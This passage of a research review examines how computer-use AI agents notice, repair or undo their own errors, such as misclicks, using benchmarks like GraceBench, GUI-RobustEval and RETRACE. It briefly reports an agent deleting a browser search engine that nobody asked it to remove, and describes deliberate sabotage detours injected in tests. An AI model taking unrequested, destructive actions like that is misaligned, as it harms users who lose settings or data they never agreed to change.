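One possible explanation is selection. A good agent may avoid the easy errors, so that most of the few it still makes are hard. Suppose any agent repairs 90% of easy errors and 40% of hard ones. A weak agent makes eight easy errors and two hard ones per hundred steps, so it repairs 80% of its errors. A better agent makes the same two hard errors but only one easy one, so it repairs 57%. The better agent appears much worse at recovery, although it is just as good at repairing either kind of error and leaves fewer unrepaired (1.3 per hundred steps instead of 2).

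The numbers in that example are invented, but GraceBench's results allow some checks of the idea. If selection were the main cause, models that deviate less should also return less often. Across the eleven models, the two rates have a moderate rank correlation with detailed instructions (0.58) but almost no correlation with short ones (−0.04).

Some pairs of models also fit the pattern poorly. GLM-5.3-Flash deviates less than GPT-5.6 Sol but returns more often. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash deviate on almost the same share of steps, but one returns from 59% of its deviations and the other from 81%.

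Comparing each model's results under short and detailed instructions weakly supports the idea that models with fewer deviations are left with harder ones. Detailed instructions reduced the deviation rate of ten of the eleven models, presumably by preventing some of the easier mistakes. If the remaining errors were harder to recover from, these ten models should have returned less often with detailed instructions than with short ones. Seven did, mostly by about two points or less. This selection effect may therefore lower GPT-5.6 Sol's figure somewhat, but it doesn't explain why both GPT models return from fewer than 60% of their deviations when most others return from 70% or more.

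The low figure is unlikely to come from a handful of odd tasks. When Zhang and colleagues split the tasks into random halves and ranked the models by recovery success on each, the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.81 with detailed instructions and 0.83 with short ones. The scoring could still explain part of the low figure. With short instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate is slightly higher than the average share of required transitions it completed, which is possible only if some successful runs skipped required transitions. If an agent takes a valid shortcut that the graph lacks, the evaluator may record a correct action as a deviation. The published figures do not show how often this happened.

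A fair comparison of recovery would give every agent the same error. Bu and colleagues do this by replaying a faulty run and letting different models continue it. GraceBench cannot do this because each model faces only its own errors, and Zhang and colleagues warn against reading its results as a ranking of general recovery skill.

The table's last column shows why neither rate is enough alone. UI-TARS-1.5-7B returns more reliably than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it deviates so often that its product is about 0.11, twice GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.05. With short instructions, the products are closer, at 0.10 and 0.08. The product is a rough measure because the deviation rate counts steps while the return rate counts whole detours, so one long detour weighs more than several short ones.

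The product doesn't rank the agents well either. Gemini 3.5 Flash has a lower product than GPT-5.6 Sol but completes about half as many tasks. Looping may explain part of the difference, since it can waste steps without adding deviations. In runs that contained a loop, Gemini 3.5 Flash spent 53% of its steps looping, compared with 39% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents can also fail without leaving the path, by stopping too soon or making no progress.

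### Misclicks counted on their own

No published study appears to give separate counts of misclicks in live desktop or web runs and of how often the agent's retry succeeds. *MatToolBench* comes closest. It examines misclicks in runs by one model, Doubao-seed-1-8, on materials-science software. About 30% of the inspected runs on graphical software contained at least one misclick. The agent corrected itself in half of those runs and never recovered in the rest.

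That would mean misclicks derailed about 15% of the inspected runs. This model failed 76% of the benchmark's graphical tasks, so if the inspected runs were typical, misclicks would account for about a fifth of its failures. But *MatToolBench* does not give the number of runs inspected, so the uncertainty could be large.

The figure also counts runs rather than clicks, so a run with one misclick counts the same as a run with nineteen, and "self-corrected" describes the run as a whole. If a run had 20 clicks and each were equally likely to miss, a 30% chance of at least one misclick would imply a misclick rate of about 1.8% per click. Misclicks on lookalike toolbar icons came in clusters in at least one run, so the actual rate per click could be much higher.

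Several studies identify grounding errors only in failed runs. *CUADebug* is one, as is *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (2026), in which human analysts attributed 11.9% of an agent's failures to visual grounding and 11.5% to repetitive loops. The grounding figure measures how often grounding errors are blamed for failure, so an agent that misclicked in every run but always corrected itself would have a figure of zero.

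Other studies record repeated clicks but don't establish how often the first one misses. *BrowserForge* (2026) found that in 29 of 100 web runs by its own small model, the agent clicked the same spot four or more times while the page stayed unchanged. It attributes this to the agent targeting an element wrongly and not noticing that the click did nothing, which is the permanent kind of miss. *AgentSynth* (2025) described the same behavior in earlier agents without giving a rate.

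Human labels on individual steps could show how often agents recover from misclicks if the labels identified both the misclicks and the recoveries. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 67,000 step labels on live desktop runs. Annotators recorded which part of the task each step was aimed at and whether it made progress. A click that makes no progress may be a misclick or an accurate click on the wrong button. *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let users flag grounding errors and self-corrections step by step while comparing two agents on tasks the users chose. Users preferred agents that corrected themselves, even when both agents completed about as much of the task.

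*ROSWORLD* (2026) counts misses and retries separately, but its agents control a simulated robot that presses physical keys and moves a mouse. A miss is an intended press that produces no input. GPT models missed on 27% to 32% of their attempts, and the other models on 40% to 70%. In 166 of the runs that used up their budget, the agent failed at the same target at least three times in a row. Most of the misses come from poor control of the robot's arm and fingers, so the rates do not apply to agents that click by sending coordinates.

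A similar count for ordinary computer use would need three things for every click: the target the agent named, the area that target occupied on the screen, and the result of the agent's next attempt at it. Choi and colleagues' labelling rule covers the first. Misclicks would still have to be separated from the rest of their grounding-error category, which also includes misplaced drags and repeated clicks on the right area that get no response.

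## Which errors do agents fail to notice or repair?

Bu and colleagues built a desktop benchmark called GUI-RobustEval to compare agents on the same mistakes, which GraceBench cannot do. Each of GUI-RobustEval's 1,216 test cases starts partway through a run that has already gone wrong, and the agent has to take over and finish the task.

### How an agent inherits an error

The mistakes come from about 1,500 failed OSWorld runs by 12 agents, including GUI-Owl-7B, UI-TARS and three versions of OpenCUA. Human experts identified the step that caused each failure and assigned it one or more of 11 error types. They also corrected any unrelated mistakes before that step.

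To set up a test case, the software restores a snapshot of the computer, replays the corrected steps and the wrong action, and then replays the next d steps of the failed run, where d is the *error depth* (0, 1, 3 or 5). The new agent receives the task and a record of the earlier steps, converted into its own history format. It can continue until the run reaches 50 steps, including the replayed ones.

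Bu and colleagues describe depth 0 in two incompatible ways. In their method section and conference slides, every replay includes the wrong action, so at depth 0 the agent takes over immediately after the error. But the appendix on the test set-up defines depth 0 as "the verified-correct prefix", and the experiments section adds the word "only". Under that definition, depth 0 contains no error and works as a control.

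The appendix deserves more weight because it describes how the researchers produced the reported scores. Some doubt remains, and outsiders could not check the code because Bu and colleagues still listed the benchmark as in preparation at the end of May 2026. The calculations below that depend on depth 0 being error-free are marked.

The benchmark reports two measures, both averaged over three runs. *Error awareness* is the share of cases in which the agent recognises, in its first thought after taking over, that something has gone wrong. A language model, Qwen3-VL-Plus, classifies these thoughts, and it agreed with human judges on at least 96% of a 200-case sample. *Post-error success* is the share of cases in which the agent then completes the task.

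The awareness measure misses agents that notice an error a little later. *When to Intervene?* (2026) traces a web agent that selected the browser's address bar at step 3 instead of the departure field on an airline's site. The agent recognised the problem at step 5 and reopened the site at step 8. If an agent like this took over right after step 3, GUI-RobustEval would count it as unaware even though it recovered.

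### Misclicks compared with other errors

The table gives the average success of five leading agents for each error type. The counts refer to failed runs, before the researchers turned each run into test cases at different depths.

| Error type | What went wrong | Failed runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing error | Wrong text, often in the wrong place | 21 | 45.4% |
| Incorrect interface element | A similar but wrong button or menu item | 64 | 43.1% |
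| Ineffective action | Nothing changed | 68 | 42.6% |
| Grounding failure | Right action, imprecise click or drag | 105 | 35.2% |
| Missed step | For example, never clicking Save | 67 | 28.6% |
| Incorrect tool usage | An invalid shortcut or command | 50 | 23.1% |
| Lack of knowledge | A poor strategy for the application | 31 | 22.9% |
| Incorrect parameter | A wrong value or option | 36 | 22.8% |
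| Misunderstood objective | Pursuing an unrelated goal | 23 | 16.7% |
| Wrong target | The wrong file, column or slide | 40 | 12.7% |
| Failure to terminate | Carrying on after the goal was reached, or when it was impossible | 13 | 11.1% |

Misclicks fall mainly under grounding failure, which also covers misplaced drags. Agents completed the task after 35% of these errors, compared with 11% to 17% for the three types at the bottom of the table. But the average across all types, weighted by frequency, is about 31%, so a grounding failure is only slightly easier to overcome than a typical error.

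The expense sheet example may explain the gap between grounding failures and wrong targets. If the agent misclicks, its history records "click B2" while the screen shows the 40 in C2, so the next agent can spot the contradiction. If the agent misread the column headings, its history records "click C2" and the screen matches, so the next agent has to recheck the instruction and the headings to find the error. This is an inference, because the published awareness figures are not broken down by error type.

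Agents did eight points worse after grounding failures than after choosing an incorrect element, even though both errors put the click in the wrong place. Small or crowded targets may make the next agent miss too. The gap could also be due to chance, because it is based on 105 and 64 failed runs. The figure for failure to terminate is based on only 13 failed runs.

The categories also overlap. If every failed run supplies one test case per depth, the 1,216 cases come from 304 runs, which have 518 labels in total. Typing errors usually accompany grounding errors that put the text in the wrong place. In another case, an agent tried to click the Extensions icon in a code editor, an unnecessary step, and opened the File menu instead. It then searched that menu for an installation option that belonged elsewhere. Bu and colleagues classify this as an ineffective action combined with incorrect tool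 usage, although it looks like a misclick.

### Why these are not recovery rates

An agent that repairs the inherited error and then fails at a later step still counts as a failure, so the success rate is lower than the recovery rate c. The error types also occur in different tasks. An instruction that misled one agent may mislead the next one for the same reason, however it judges the earlier steps. Some of the gap between misclicks and misunderstood objectives may therefore come from harder tasks rather than harder repairs.

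Two other features of the test make success more likely. First, the experts' corrected steps give the agent a head start. Qwen3-VL-Plus completes 35.2% of ordinary OSWorld tasks from the beginning but 46.1% of the benchmark's cases at depth 1, even though the error is certainly present in those cases. Second, the agent that takes over is often a different model from the one that made the error, and it may not share that model's permanent misses.

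The averages by type appear to cover all four depths. If depth 0 is a control, about a quarter of the runs averaged into the 35.2% figure contained no error, so the success rate after a grounding failure was probably lower.

### The effect of delay

Agents succeed less often the later they take over. The table covers eight of the twelve tested models and shows the relative fall, calculated from the scores. Bu and colleagues trained RoTS-32B on examples of recovery.

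| Model | Awareness | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jedi-7B with GPT 5.1 | 34.6% | 55.8% | 44.2% | 32.2% | 29.1% | 48% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 65.4% | 55.1% | 46.1% | 36.9% | 33.5% | 39% |
| RoTS-32B | 58.8% | 49.7% | 41.8% | 36.5% | 33.2% | 33% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 50.3% | 45.5% | 37.2% | 28.6% | 25.9% | 43% |
| OpenCUA-7B | 46.3% | 40.7% | 30.3% | 23.3% | 19.0% | 53% |
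| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 38.0% | 39.6% | 34.2% | 27.8% | 23.3% | 41% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 5.9% | 28.7% | 15.6% | 8.1% | 10.4% | 64% |
| GPT 5.1 | 33.9% | 23.4% | 16.5% | 13.1% | 11.2% | 52% |

The paper reports a fall of 53% for OpenCUA-32B, but the scores show a fall of 43%. With the corrected figure, OpenCUA-32B loses noticeably less than the smaller OpenCUA model.

Most of the drop in success comes early. Averaged over all twelve models, success is 40.8% at depth 0, 32.4% at depth 1, 25.3% at depth 3 and 22.6% at depth 5. The first extra step lowers success by about eight points, while each of the last two lowers it by between one and two points.

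If the depth-0 runs are error-free, these scores also give a rough estimate of the recovery rate c, the factor by which an error multiplies an agent's chance of completing the task. Dividing Qwen3-VL-Plus's score at depth 1 by its score at depth 0 gives a c of about 0.84, and using its depth-5 score instead gives 0.61. With the 5% error rate assumed earlier, the chance of completing 50 steps is 65% at the first value and 36% at the second. Both values cover errors of every kind, made by a mixture of agents. If the depth-0 runs did contain the error, the ratios measure only how much delay lowers the score and give no estimate of c.

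Bu and colleagues suggest two likely reasons for the fall: the computer's state moves further from the goal, and the record of the intervening steps misleads the agent. In the expense sheet, the screenshot taken right after the misclick shows a 40 under Notes and an empty B2. A few steps later, the agent may be working in another window, where nothing looks wrong. The error then remains only in the history, where the benchmark stores each past step as a short description of the action plus the code that performed it. For a misclick, the description would read "click B2". The code contains the true coordinates, but these are hard to interpret without the matching screenshot.

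Agents usually keep only a limited number of screenshots. Bu and colleagues trained their own models with at most five past screenshots, so by depth 5 the screen on which the agent chose the wrong click is gone. Choi and colleagues treat "assuming a failed action succeeded" as a reasoning failure rather than a grounding error, and agents can easily make this assumption when the history records the click as done. Bu and colleagues did not run an experiment that gave agents the same wrong screen with and without the misleading history, which could show how much each of the two causes contributes.

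One of their cases shows how a series of plausible steps can lead an agent away from the task. A user wanted Chrome to stop opening a particular website at startup. The original agent selected the correct setting but then went to the Appearance page and on to the search engine settings, where it opened a menu beside one of the search engines. OpenCUA took over at depth 5 and deleted Bing from the list, which nobody had asked for. The Chrome settings page showed no error, and the history looked like an attempt to tidy up the search engines. A model trained by Bu and colleagues, taking over from the same point, returned to the startup settings and removed the unwanted site.

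Misclicks are often less prone to this kind of delay, unless the agent takes several actions before checking the screen again or the misclick changes something the screen doesn't show.

### Noticing without repairing

GPT 5.1 noticed 33.9% of the errors when it worked alone and 34.6% when it decided what to do and a separate grounding model, Jedi-7B, located the targets on the screen. But success at depth 0 was 23.4% alone and 55.8% with Jedi-7B.

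Accurate clicking seems to have helped the agent with the whole task, including any repairs, without making it much better at recovery in particular. With Jedi-7B as a separate grounding model, success is about 2.4 to 2.7 times as high at every depth, and the relative fall from depth 0 to depth 5 is nearly the same, 48% instead of 52%. If depth 0 is a control, the agent had the same advantage when there was nothing to repair. This explanation is simpler than that of Bu and colleagues, who conclude that the grounding model helps the agent recover better with the same awareness of its errors.

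An agent can also succeed without showing awareness. GUI-Owl-7B recognised an error in only 5.9% of cases but completed about 11% of the tasks at depths 1 to 5. It may have noticed some errors after its first thought, overwritten a wrong value while working, or inherited an action that did no lasting harm. Bu and colleagues call awareness a prerequisite for recovery, but awareness as they measure it cannot be strictly necessary.

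Awareness still seems to matter for older errors. Among the ten models with a published awareness figure, those that noticed more errors lost a smaller share of their success between depth 0 and depth 5 (rank correlation 0.75).

Comparisons between models need some caution. Bu and colleagues acknowledge that converting one agent's history into another's format is imperfect, and they claim only that the trend within each agent remains valid. They tested only desktop tasks, not phone tasks. They disclose that they all work for Alibaba Cloud Computing, which developed the Qwen-VL models. The two most aware models, Qwen3-VL-Plus and Qwen3-VL-Flash, are from that series, and Qwen3-VL-Plus also judged awareness. On the sample of its own answers, it agreed with human judges 97% of the time, so favouritism in the judging is unlikely to explain its lead.

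### Newer agents and longer tasks

In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) used a similar method with newer agents and much longer tasks. They chained everyday office and personal tasks into workflows across up to 17 applications, with runs averaging about 60 steps. From 619 failures by six agents, they built 2,250 starting points at depths of 0 to 25 steps after the root cause. Here, depth 0 clearly includes the error. Each agent resumed its own failed runs without a warning and had up to 100 more steps.

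No agent noticed more than 44% of its errors at any depth, although the judge checked the first three pieces of reasoning after the takeover. The best completion rate was 25.5%, for GPT 5.5 at depth 20, even though one success in three attempts counted as completion. That rate is based on few cases, because only 69 of the 2,250 starting points across all six depths came from GPT 5.5.

Solving more tasks did not make an agent better at noticing its own errors. Kimi-K3 solved 66.9% of the original, shorter tasks from a clean start in three attempts but noticed only 8% to 19% of its errors, while OpenCUA-72B solved 5.1% and noticed 14% to 26%. Selection effects may contribute to this difference, as in GraceBench.

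Averaged over the six agents, 15.6% of runs passed the final check when the agent recognised a problem, only slightly more than the 12.2% when it did not. Agents often identified the problem but left the affected data unchanged or repaired only some of the consequences. Noticing the problem may not have caused this difference, because obvious errors may also be easier to fix. These pass rates seem to come from a more lenient check than the 25.5% figure, since one agent passed 31% of its individual runs while unaware of the error.

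Hu and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on examples of recovery. Its awareness rose from 19.9% to 35.2%, but its completion rate on inherited errors rose only from 0.2% to 1.9%.

With longer delays, agents can notice more errors but repair fewer. EvoCUA-32B, which supplied 613 of the starting points, noticed 24.7% of errors at depth 0 and 32.7% at depth 20, while its completion rate fell from 6.4% to 4.6%. Hu and colleagues suggest that as the consequences of an error spread, they become easier to see but their cause becomes harder to find. The agents keep only 20 screenshots, so they lose the one showing the original mistake between depths 20 and 25. All four agents that had completed any tasks at depth 20 did worse at depth 25.

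The set of errors changes with depth, though. Hu and colleagues excluded any starting point that came after the error had become obvious in the original run, so the number of cases falls from 602 at depth 0 to 231 at depth 25. The cases that remain at greater depths are the errors that took longest to become obvious.

Few of the root causes were misclicks. Grounding failures, which here include typing without the right field selected, accounted for 6.0%, and choosing the wrong interface element accounted for another 7.3%. In GUI-RobustEval, about a third of the failed runs carry the grounding label, assuming there were 304 failed runs. Some of Hu and colleagues' agents could use the command line, so they had less need to click. Hu and colleagues also count only harmful actions that the agent did not undo, so the low share could mean that misclicks were rare or that agents usually repaired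 them.

Errors took a median of 17 steps to show, and in 60% of the failures where the error became evident at all, it did so only at the last step. Hu and colleagues expect execution errors, the class that includes misclicks, to show in the next screenshot. Even then, the agent may respond badly. In one run, an agent tried to write a post on a networking site without first selecting the text box, so the text went into the browser's search bar. The next screenshot showed the post still empty, but the agent typed the text again in the same way. In another run, an agent had the right order ready for review but clicked the same spot more than sixty times without placing it.

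## Can agents restore the state they had before the error?

Forward repair gets harder as an error spreads, because the agent has to find and fix each consequence. If the agent can instead restore the state it had before the error, it removes them all at once. Bang and colleagues built a test called RETRACE to measure how often agents can do this.

### How RETRACE works

Each test case starts from a run in which the agent completed its task, and has four stages:

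1. The researchers replay the run's actions three times and discard the run unless it succeeds every time.
2. They choose a step in the run as the target. They replay the actions up to that point, then tell a second copy of the same model to leave the task. They keep the case only if the task's automatic checker now reports a failure.
3. The agent takes over and can act for a limited number of steps, up to ten.
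4. From wherever the agent stops, the software replays the remaining actions of the original run. The agent passes if the task succeeds and if the screen where it stopped was almost identical to the target screen.

In the main tests the detour lasts one action, or two for GPT-5.4, which tends to start by requesting a screenshot. A longer version lasts five actions. The second copy's instructions require a "significant drift" and rule out minor mistakes, so the detours are larger than most misclicks. RETRACE's results therefore measure restoration after deliberate sabotage rather than after misclicks.

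The final replay is meant to catch changes that the screen doesn't show. Suppose the agent has to save a letter in the program's default format, and the detour changes that default in a settings window. Once the agent closes the window, the letter looks the same as before, so a comparison of screenshots would count the state as restored. But when the software replays the original click on Save, the program writes the wrong kind of file and the task fails.

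Replay reveals a hidden change only if the later actions or the final check depend on it. If the detour had changed the spell-checker's language instead, the file would probably still pass the check.

Twelve annotators judged samples of the results. When the two checks disagreed, the screenshot check matched the annotators 61% of the time and the replay check 39%. Requiring both to pass raised agreement to 81%. The combined test fails every case where the checks disagree, so the annotators must have considered about 19% of these cases restored, which suggests RETRACE is slightly too strict. But the annotators worked from screenshots and action logs, so they could have missed hidden changes too.

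### Agents that simply continue

Bang and colleagues first let the agents continue the task without telling them that anything had gone wrong. The table shows how often each agent restored the target state on OSWorld, averaged over three sets of cases.

| Agent | Up to 2 steps | Up to 4 steps | Up to 5 steps | Up to 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.0% | 13.3% | 8.8% | 6.4% |
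| GPT-5.4 | 17.9% | 6.3% | 5.8% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 7.3% | 6.1% | 5.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 7.3% | 7.8% | 12.3% | 7.8% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 0.9% | 2.0% | 0.9% | 1.4% |

In the main experiments, which also used WindowsAgentArena, a similar set of tasks on Windows, EvoCUA-32B averaged below 1%.

Three of the five agents did worse when they had more steps. Bang and colleagues conclude that extra steps do not solve the problem, but the scoring probably explains part of the drop. An agent with ten steps might close an unwanted window and then continue the task past the target state, so its final screen no longer matches the target and RETRACE records a failure. With only two steps, the same agent might have stopped at or near the target.

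Zhang and colleagues report much higher return rates in GraceBench, largely because they count any valid screen as a return. RETRACE requires the agent to return to one particular earlier state and gives no credit for forward repair. An agent that deletes a stray 40 from the notes column and enters it in B2 has repaired the expense sheet, but it fails RETRACE because B2 was empty in the target state. The errors also differ, since GraceBench's agents made their own mistakes.

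The low rates therefore suggest that agents rarely try to go back after an error, but they don't show that agents are unable to. Bang and colleagues compared the agents' written reasoning with the wording of instructions to restore a state and found little similarity. They did not count how often agents pressed undo.

### Agents told to go back

In a second set of tests, the agents received a screenshot of the target state and an instruction to return to it. Some versions also included the history up to the error, the history up to the target, or a summary of how the run reached the target. Restoration rates rose by an average of 17.86 percentage points across the two benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-9B gained the most, though none restored the state every time.

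Bang and colleagues conclude that agents have a latent ability to restore earlier states but do not use it. However, the instruction includes a notice that an error has occurred, the state to return to, and a request to stop there. The first two remove much of the work of noticing and diagnosing the error, and the third removes the penalty for carrying on with the task. The gain shows that agents can often restore an earlier state once someone else has decided that they need to.

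The two agents trained specifically for computer use gained less. Bang and colleagues suggest that training on runs that only move forwards may weaken the ability to go back. They did not test the same model before and after such training, so other differences between the models could explain the smaller gains.

Results for UI-TARS-1.5-7B and EvoCUA-32B are also mixed. With a summary of the earlier steps, UI-TARS-1.5-7B restored the state after 27% to 32% of one-action detours on OSWorld, depending on the sampling settings, compared with 7% to 12% when it simply continued. EvoCUA-32B stayed below 5% in the same test but restored the state in 14% to 20% of cases on Windows. After five-action detours on OSWorld, it restored the state in 20.6% of cases at one setting and 6.3% when only the limit on output length changed, so results from a single setting can be misleading.

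### Does going back help to finish the task?

Bang and colleagues measured the benefit of perfect restoration using 83 failed OSWorld runs by EvoCUA-32B. A language model marked the step where each error became visible. The researchers then reset the computer, replayed the run's actions up to an earlier step, and let the agent continue from there. The agent got five attempts from each starting point.

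Resuming the task from an intermediate step worked better than starting over, whether that step was the one just before the visible error, a random earlier one, or one selected by a language model. The advantage was largest with few attempts and shrank with more, because starting over repeatedly also gave the agent more chances to succeed. Since even a random earlier step helped, some of the benefit probably comes from keeping correct work rather than from locating the error precisely.

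In this test, the researchers restored the earlier state themselves. For the full task, they had the agent's own model do it. One language model checked each step for errors, and another chose the step to return to. The agent's model then had ten steps to get back there before resuming the task. The table shows success on OSWorld with and without this procedure.

| Agent | Information given for restoration | Runs | Without | With | Change |
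|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | No history | 3 | 39.4% ± 1.2 | 40.2% ± 1.8 | +0.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | History up to the error | 3 | 39.4% ± 1.2 | 40.5% ± 1.0 | +1.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Summary | 3 | 39.4% ± 1.2 | 41.1% ± 3.1 | +1.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | History up to the target | 3 | 39.4% ± 1.2 | 44.3% ± 1.9 | +4.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Summary | 2 | 38.8% ± 0.6 | 41.6% ± 4.1 | +2.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Summary | 2 | 70.3% ± 0.7 | 71.8% ± 1.5 | +1.5 |
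| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Summary | 2 | 17.3% ± 1.6 | 15.7% ± 0.7 | −1.5 |
| EvoCUA-32B | Summary | 2 | 54.9% ± 4.4 | 51.6% ± 2.5 | −3.3 |

Only the gain of 4.9 points clearly exceeds the variation between runs. If the ± values are standard deviations, its 95% interval runs from about 1 to 9 points. This result still needs to be replicated, because with eight comparisons, chance alone would produce at least one difference that strong roughly one time in five. Variation between runs could explain the gain for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and both decreases.

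Bang and colleagues take the falls as evidence that poor restoration can harm an agent. The numbers are too weak to establish this, but the logs show how it could happen. After each attempt, the procedure cuts the agent's history back to the target step and adds a note saying that the computer has been restored. If the restoration failed, the note is false and the history no longer includes the detour. In one run, a terminal window covered the document after a failed restoration, but the agent scrolled as though a list of fonts were still open.

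An earlier system, *BEAP-Agent* (Lu, Weng and colleagues, 2026), produced a gain of similar size. It uses GPT-4o to plan and track progress, and UI-TARS-1.5-7B to operate the computer. When the tracker marks a route as failed, the agent backtracks with ordinary clicks and keystrokes, and the planner then avoids that route. The agent can go back several steps because its designers found that errors often become apparent only several actions later.

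Lu and colleagues' agent tried backtracking in 35.8% of OSWorld tasks. It reached a valid state in 65.5% of its attempts, which took 2.72 steps on average. The tracker itself determined what counted as valid, so this is a weaker standard than RETRACE's. Overall success was 28.2% with backtracking and 26.3% without it, a difference of about seven of the 369 tasks. Lu and colleagues don't report the spread across runs.

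### Rollback through the browser

The controlling program can also perform a *rollback*, restoring an earlier state without relying on the agent's clicks. On the web, the simplest method uses the browser's history. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Web Agents with Explicit Rollback Mechanisms*, record the address of the page at every step. After each action, a language model chooses either to continue or to return to a specific earlier step. To return, the program loads that step's address and deletes the later steps from the agent's history.

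In tests on live websites with four language models and two benchmarks, agents with rollback had a higher average success rate than agents with only the ordinary back button in all eight comparisons. Each test was run three times, and the gains ranged from 1 to 7 points. For example, Llama 3.3 70B's success rate on the WebVoyager benchmark rose from 38.1% ± 1.7 to 44.3% ± 1.3. Some of the individual gains could be noise, but chance is unlikely to explain all eight.

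The agents read a text description of each page instead of a screenshot, so they did not have to click by coordinates. The gains therefore come from escaping bad choices and unhelpful pages, and the effect on misclicks could be different.

Loading an old address restores only the parts of a page that the address determines. This works well for search results or a product page. It does not remove an item from a shopping basket, and it may not bring back text the agent typed into a form. In an online version of the expense sheet, the address is probably the same before and after the misclick, so if the sheet saves automatically, reloading it will show the stray 40 again.

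### Resetting and replaying

Resetting the environment and replaying earlier actions is a more general method. *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) uses it to let an agent explore. At each step the agent proposes up to five actions, and the program tries them while a language model scores the resulting pages. If another branch looks more promising, the program resets the website and replays the actions that lead there. When the search ends, the program commits to the path with the highest score.

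Koh and colleagues chose replay over the back button because going back can lose the scroll position and any text already entered. Tree search raised GPT-4o's success rate from 18.9% to 26.4% on VisualWebArena, which has 910 tasks on copies of shopping, classified-advertisement and forum sites. The agent picked elements by number, so this result isn't about misclicks either. Rollback alone doesn't necessarily explain the gain, since the search also compares several options before committing to one.

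In a test of resets without replay on a sample of 200 tasks, the agent also made several complete attempts at each task, starting from the beginning each time, and a language model picked the best. Success levelled off at about 30% after seven attempts, compared with 24.5% for a single attempt without search. Tree search reached 32% with roughly the compute of five attempts, and 37% with more compute. It reached 43.5% when a perfect judge of success replaced the language model's scores, so an agent that can return to any earlier state still has to recognise which one is worth returning to.

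Tree search can need up to 20 times as many calls to the language model as ordinary operation. Replay needs no new decisions from the model, but it takes time. At the 5% error rate and 80% recovery rate assumed earlier, a successful 50-step episode contains about two repaired errors. If these occur at random points, the program replays about 25 actions for each, which roughly doubles the number of actions in the episode.

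Replay also assumes that the same actions produce the same result each time, but RETRACE suggests that they don't always. Only 64.4% of the starting points that Bang and colleagues took from successful runs replayed successfully all three times. If failures were independent, about one in seven replays failed, even on virtual machines built for testing. Slow loading alone can make a recorded click land in the wrong place.

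*WebOperator* (2025) makes replay safer by trying it in a second browser tab. It compares each page with a record of the original and switches the agent to the restored state only if every page matches. It can also shorten the replay by jumping to a checkpoint saved partway through. The second tab protects the agent's current page, but both tabs may still share the same account on the website's server.

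### Snapshots and the agent's memory

If the software runs in a virtual machine or an emulator, it may be possible to save a complete snapshot and load it later. Unlike replay, loading a snapshot does not depend on old clicks landing in the right place. It can restore hidden settings stored on the machine, but it cannot undo effects outside it. *PrecogUI* (2026) uses snapshots only in emulators with a built-in function for saving their state, and otherwise tries to navigate back. Across three sets of long tasks, 69.7% to 73.1% of the episodes that triggered a recovery resumed successfully. These figures combine both methods, so they do not measure how reliable snapshots are on their own.

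After the software is restored, an agent may act on a screen that is no longer there if its history still describes the abandoned attempt as the current state. But if the history omits the attempt completely, the agent has no reason to choose differently and may repeat its error, as most of the resumed CUADebug runs did. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's history together with the software and adds a separate memory of the abandoned attempt, so the agent can use what it learned.

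## Which misclicks cannot be undone?

Restoring a snapshot can't recall an email that a misclick has sent, though it can bring back an overwritten formula. The lasting damage from a misclick depends first on where it lands. In *ConClick*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 161,640 predicted clicks from ten models given screenshots and instructions to click something. For the median model, 74% to 89% of the wrong clicks hit another interface element rather than empty background, depending on the dataset. Random clicks would have hit one 23% to 39% of the time.

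In the study's example, "Pay now" sits beside "Review details" on an invoice page. Wrong clicks were densest around the target, but the largest group landed outside a box three times the target's width and height, so a dangerous button doesn't have to be next to the right one to be clicked by mistake. The models only predicted clicks, so the study doesn't show how many would have done harm. Some errors may also have been misread instructions rather than misclicks.

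### Four classes of effect

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) classifies actions by their effects outside the agent. The paper studies how much it sets an agent back when a user changes the instructions halfway through a task, but the same classes apply to mistakes.

| Class | What would put it right | Example of a misclick |
|---|---|---|
| No lasting effect | Nothing needs to | Opening the wrong menu |
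| Exactly reversible | An opposite action that leaves no trace | Ticking the wrong box in a form the agent has not submitted |
| Compensable | A further action that leads to an acceptable result, at some cost | Sending a colleague a draft with a wrong figure, then a correction |
| Irreversible | Nothing, or only something prohibitively expensive | Sending bank details to an outside mailing list |

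Zhai and colleagues prove that no planner can avoid having to compensate for the action once it has happened. The proof follows directly from the definitions. In practice, it means that a more capable model can make fewer such misclicks but still has to compensate for each one it makes.

In *Task-State Governance*, Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) apply a similar division to clicks and keystrokes in ordinary software. They count clearing a draft text field as reversible, sending a mistaken notification as compensable because a cancellation can follow, and completing a financial settlement as irreversible.

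Researchers disagree about whether a sent email is reversible. Zhai and colleagues class it as compensable. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) classes any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message, because the recipients may already have read it. Each view fits some messages, since a correction is enough for a wrong figure but not for leaked bank details. The classification should therefore depend on the content and the recipient as well as the act of sending.

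Waghmare and Sufi also set three conditions for exact restoration:

- A complete record of the earlier state exists.
- The agent's own account has the authority to write that state back.
- Nobody outside has seen the change, received it or acted on it.

They add a class between compensable and irreversible for effects that are hard to recover from, where the repair needs a person or an outside process. For example, if an agent accidentally removes its own editing rights, only an administrator may be able to restore them.

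### The same button in a different state

Whether an agent can undo a deletion depends on the state of the software. If the file goes to a recycle bin, the agent can restore it until somebody empties the bin. If the same click deletes a file from a network drive, there may be no bin. Many programs also discard their undo history when they close, and some do so when they save.

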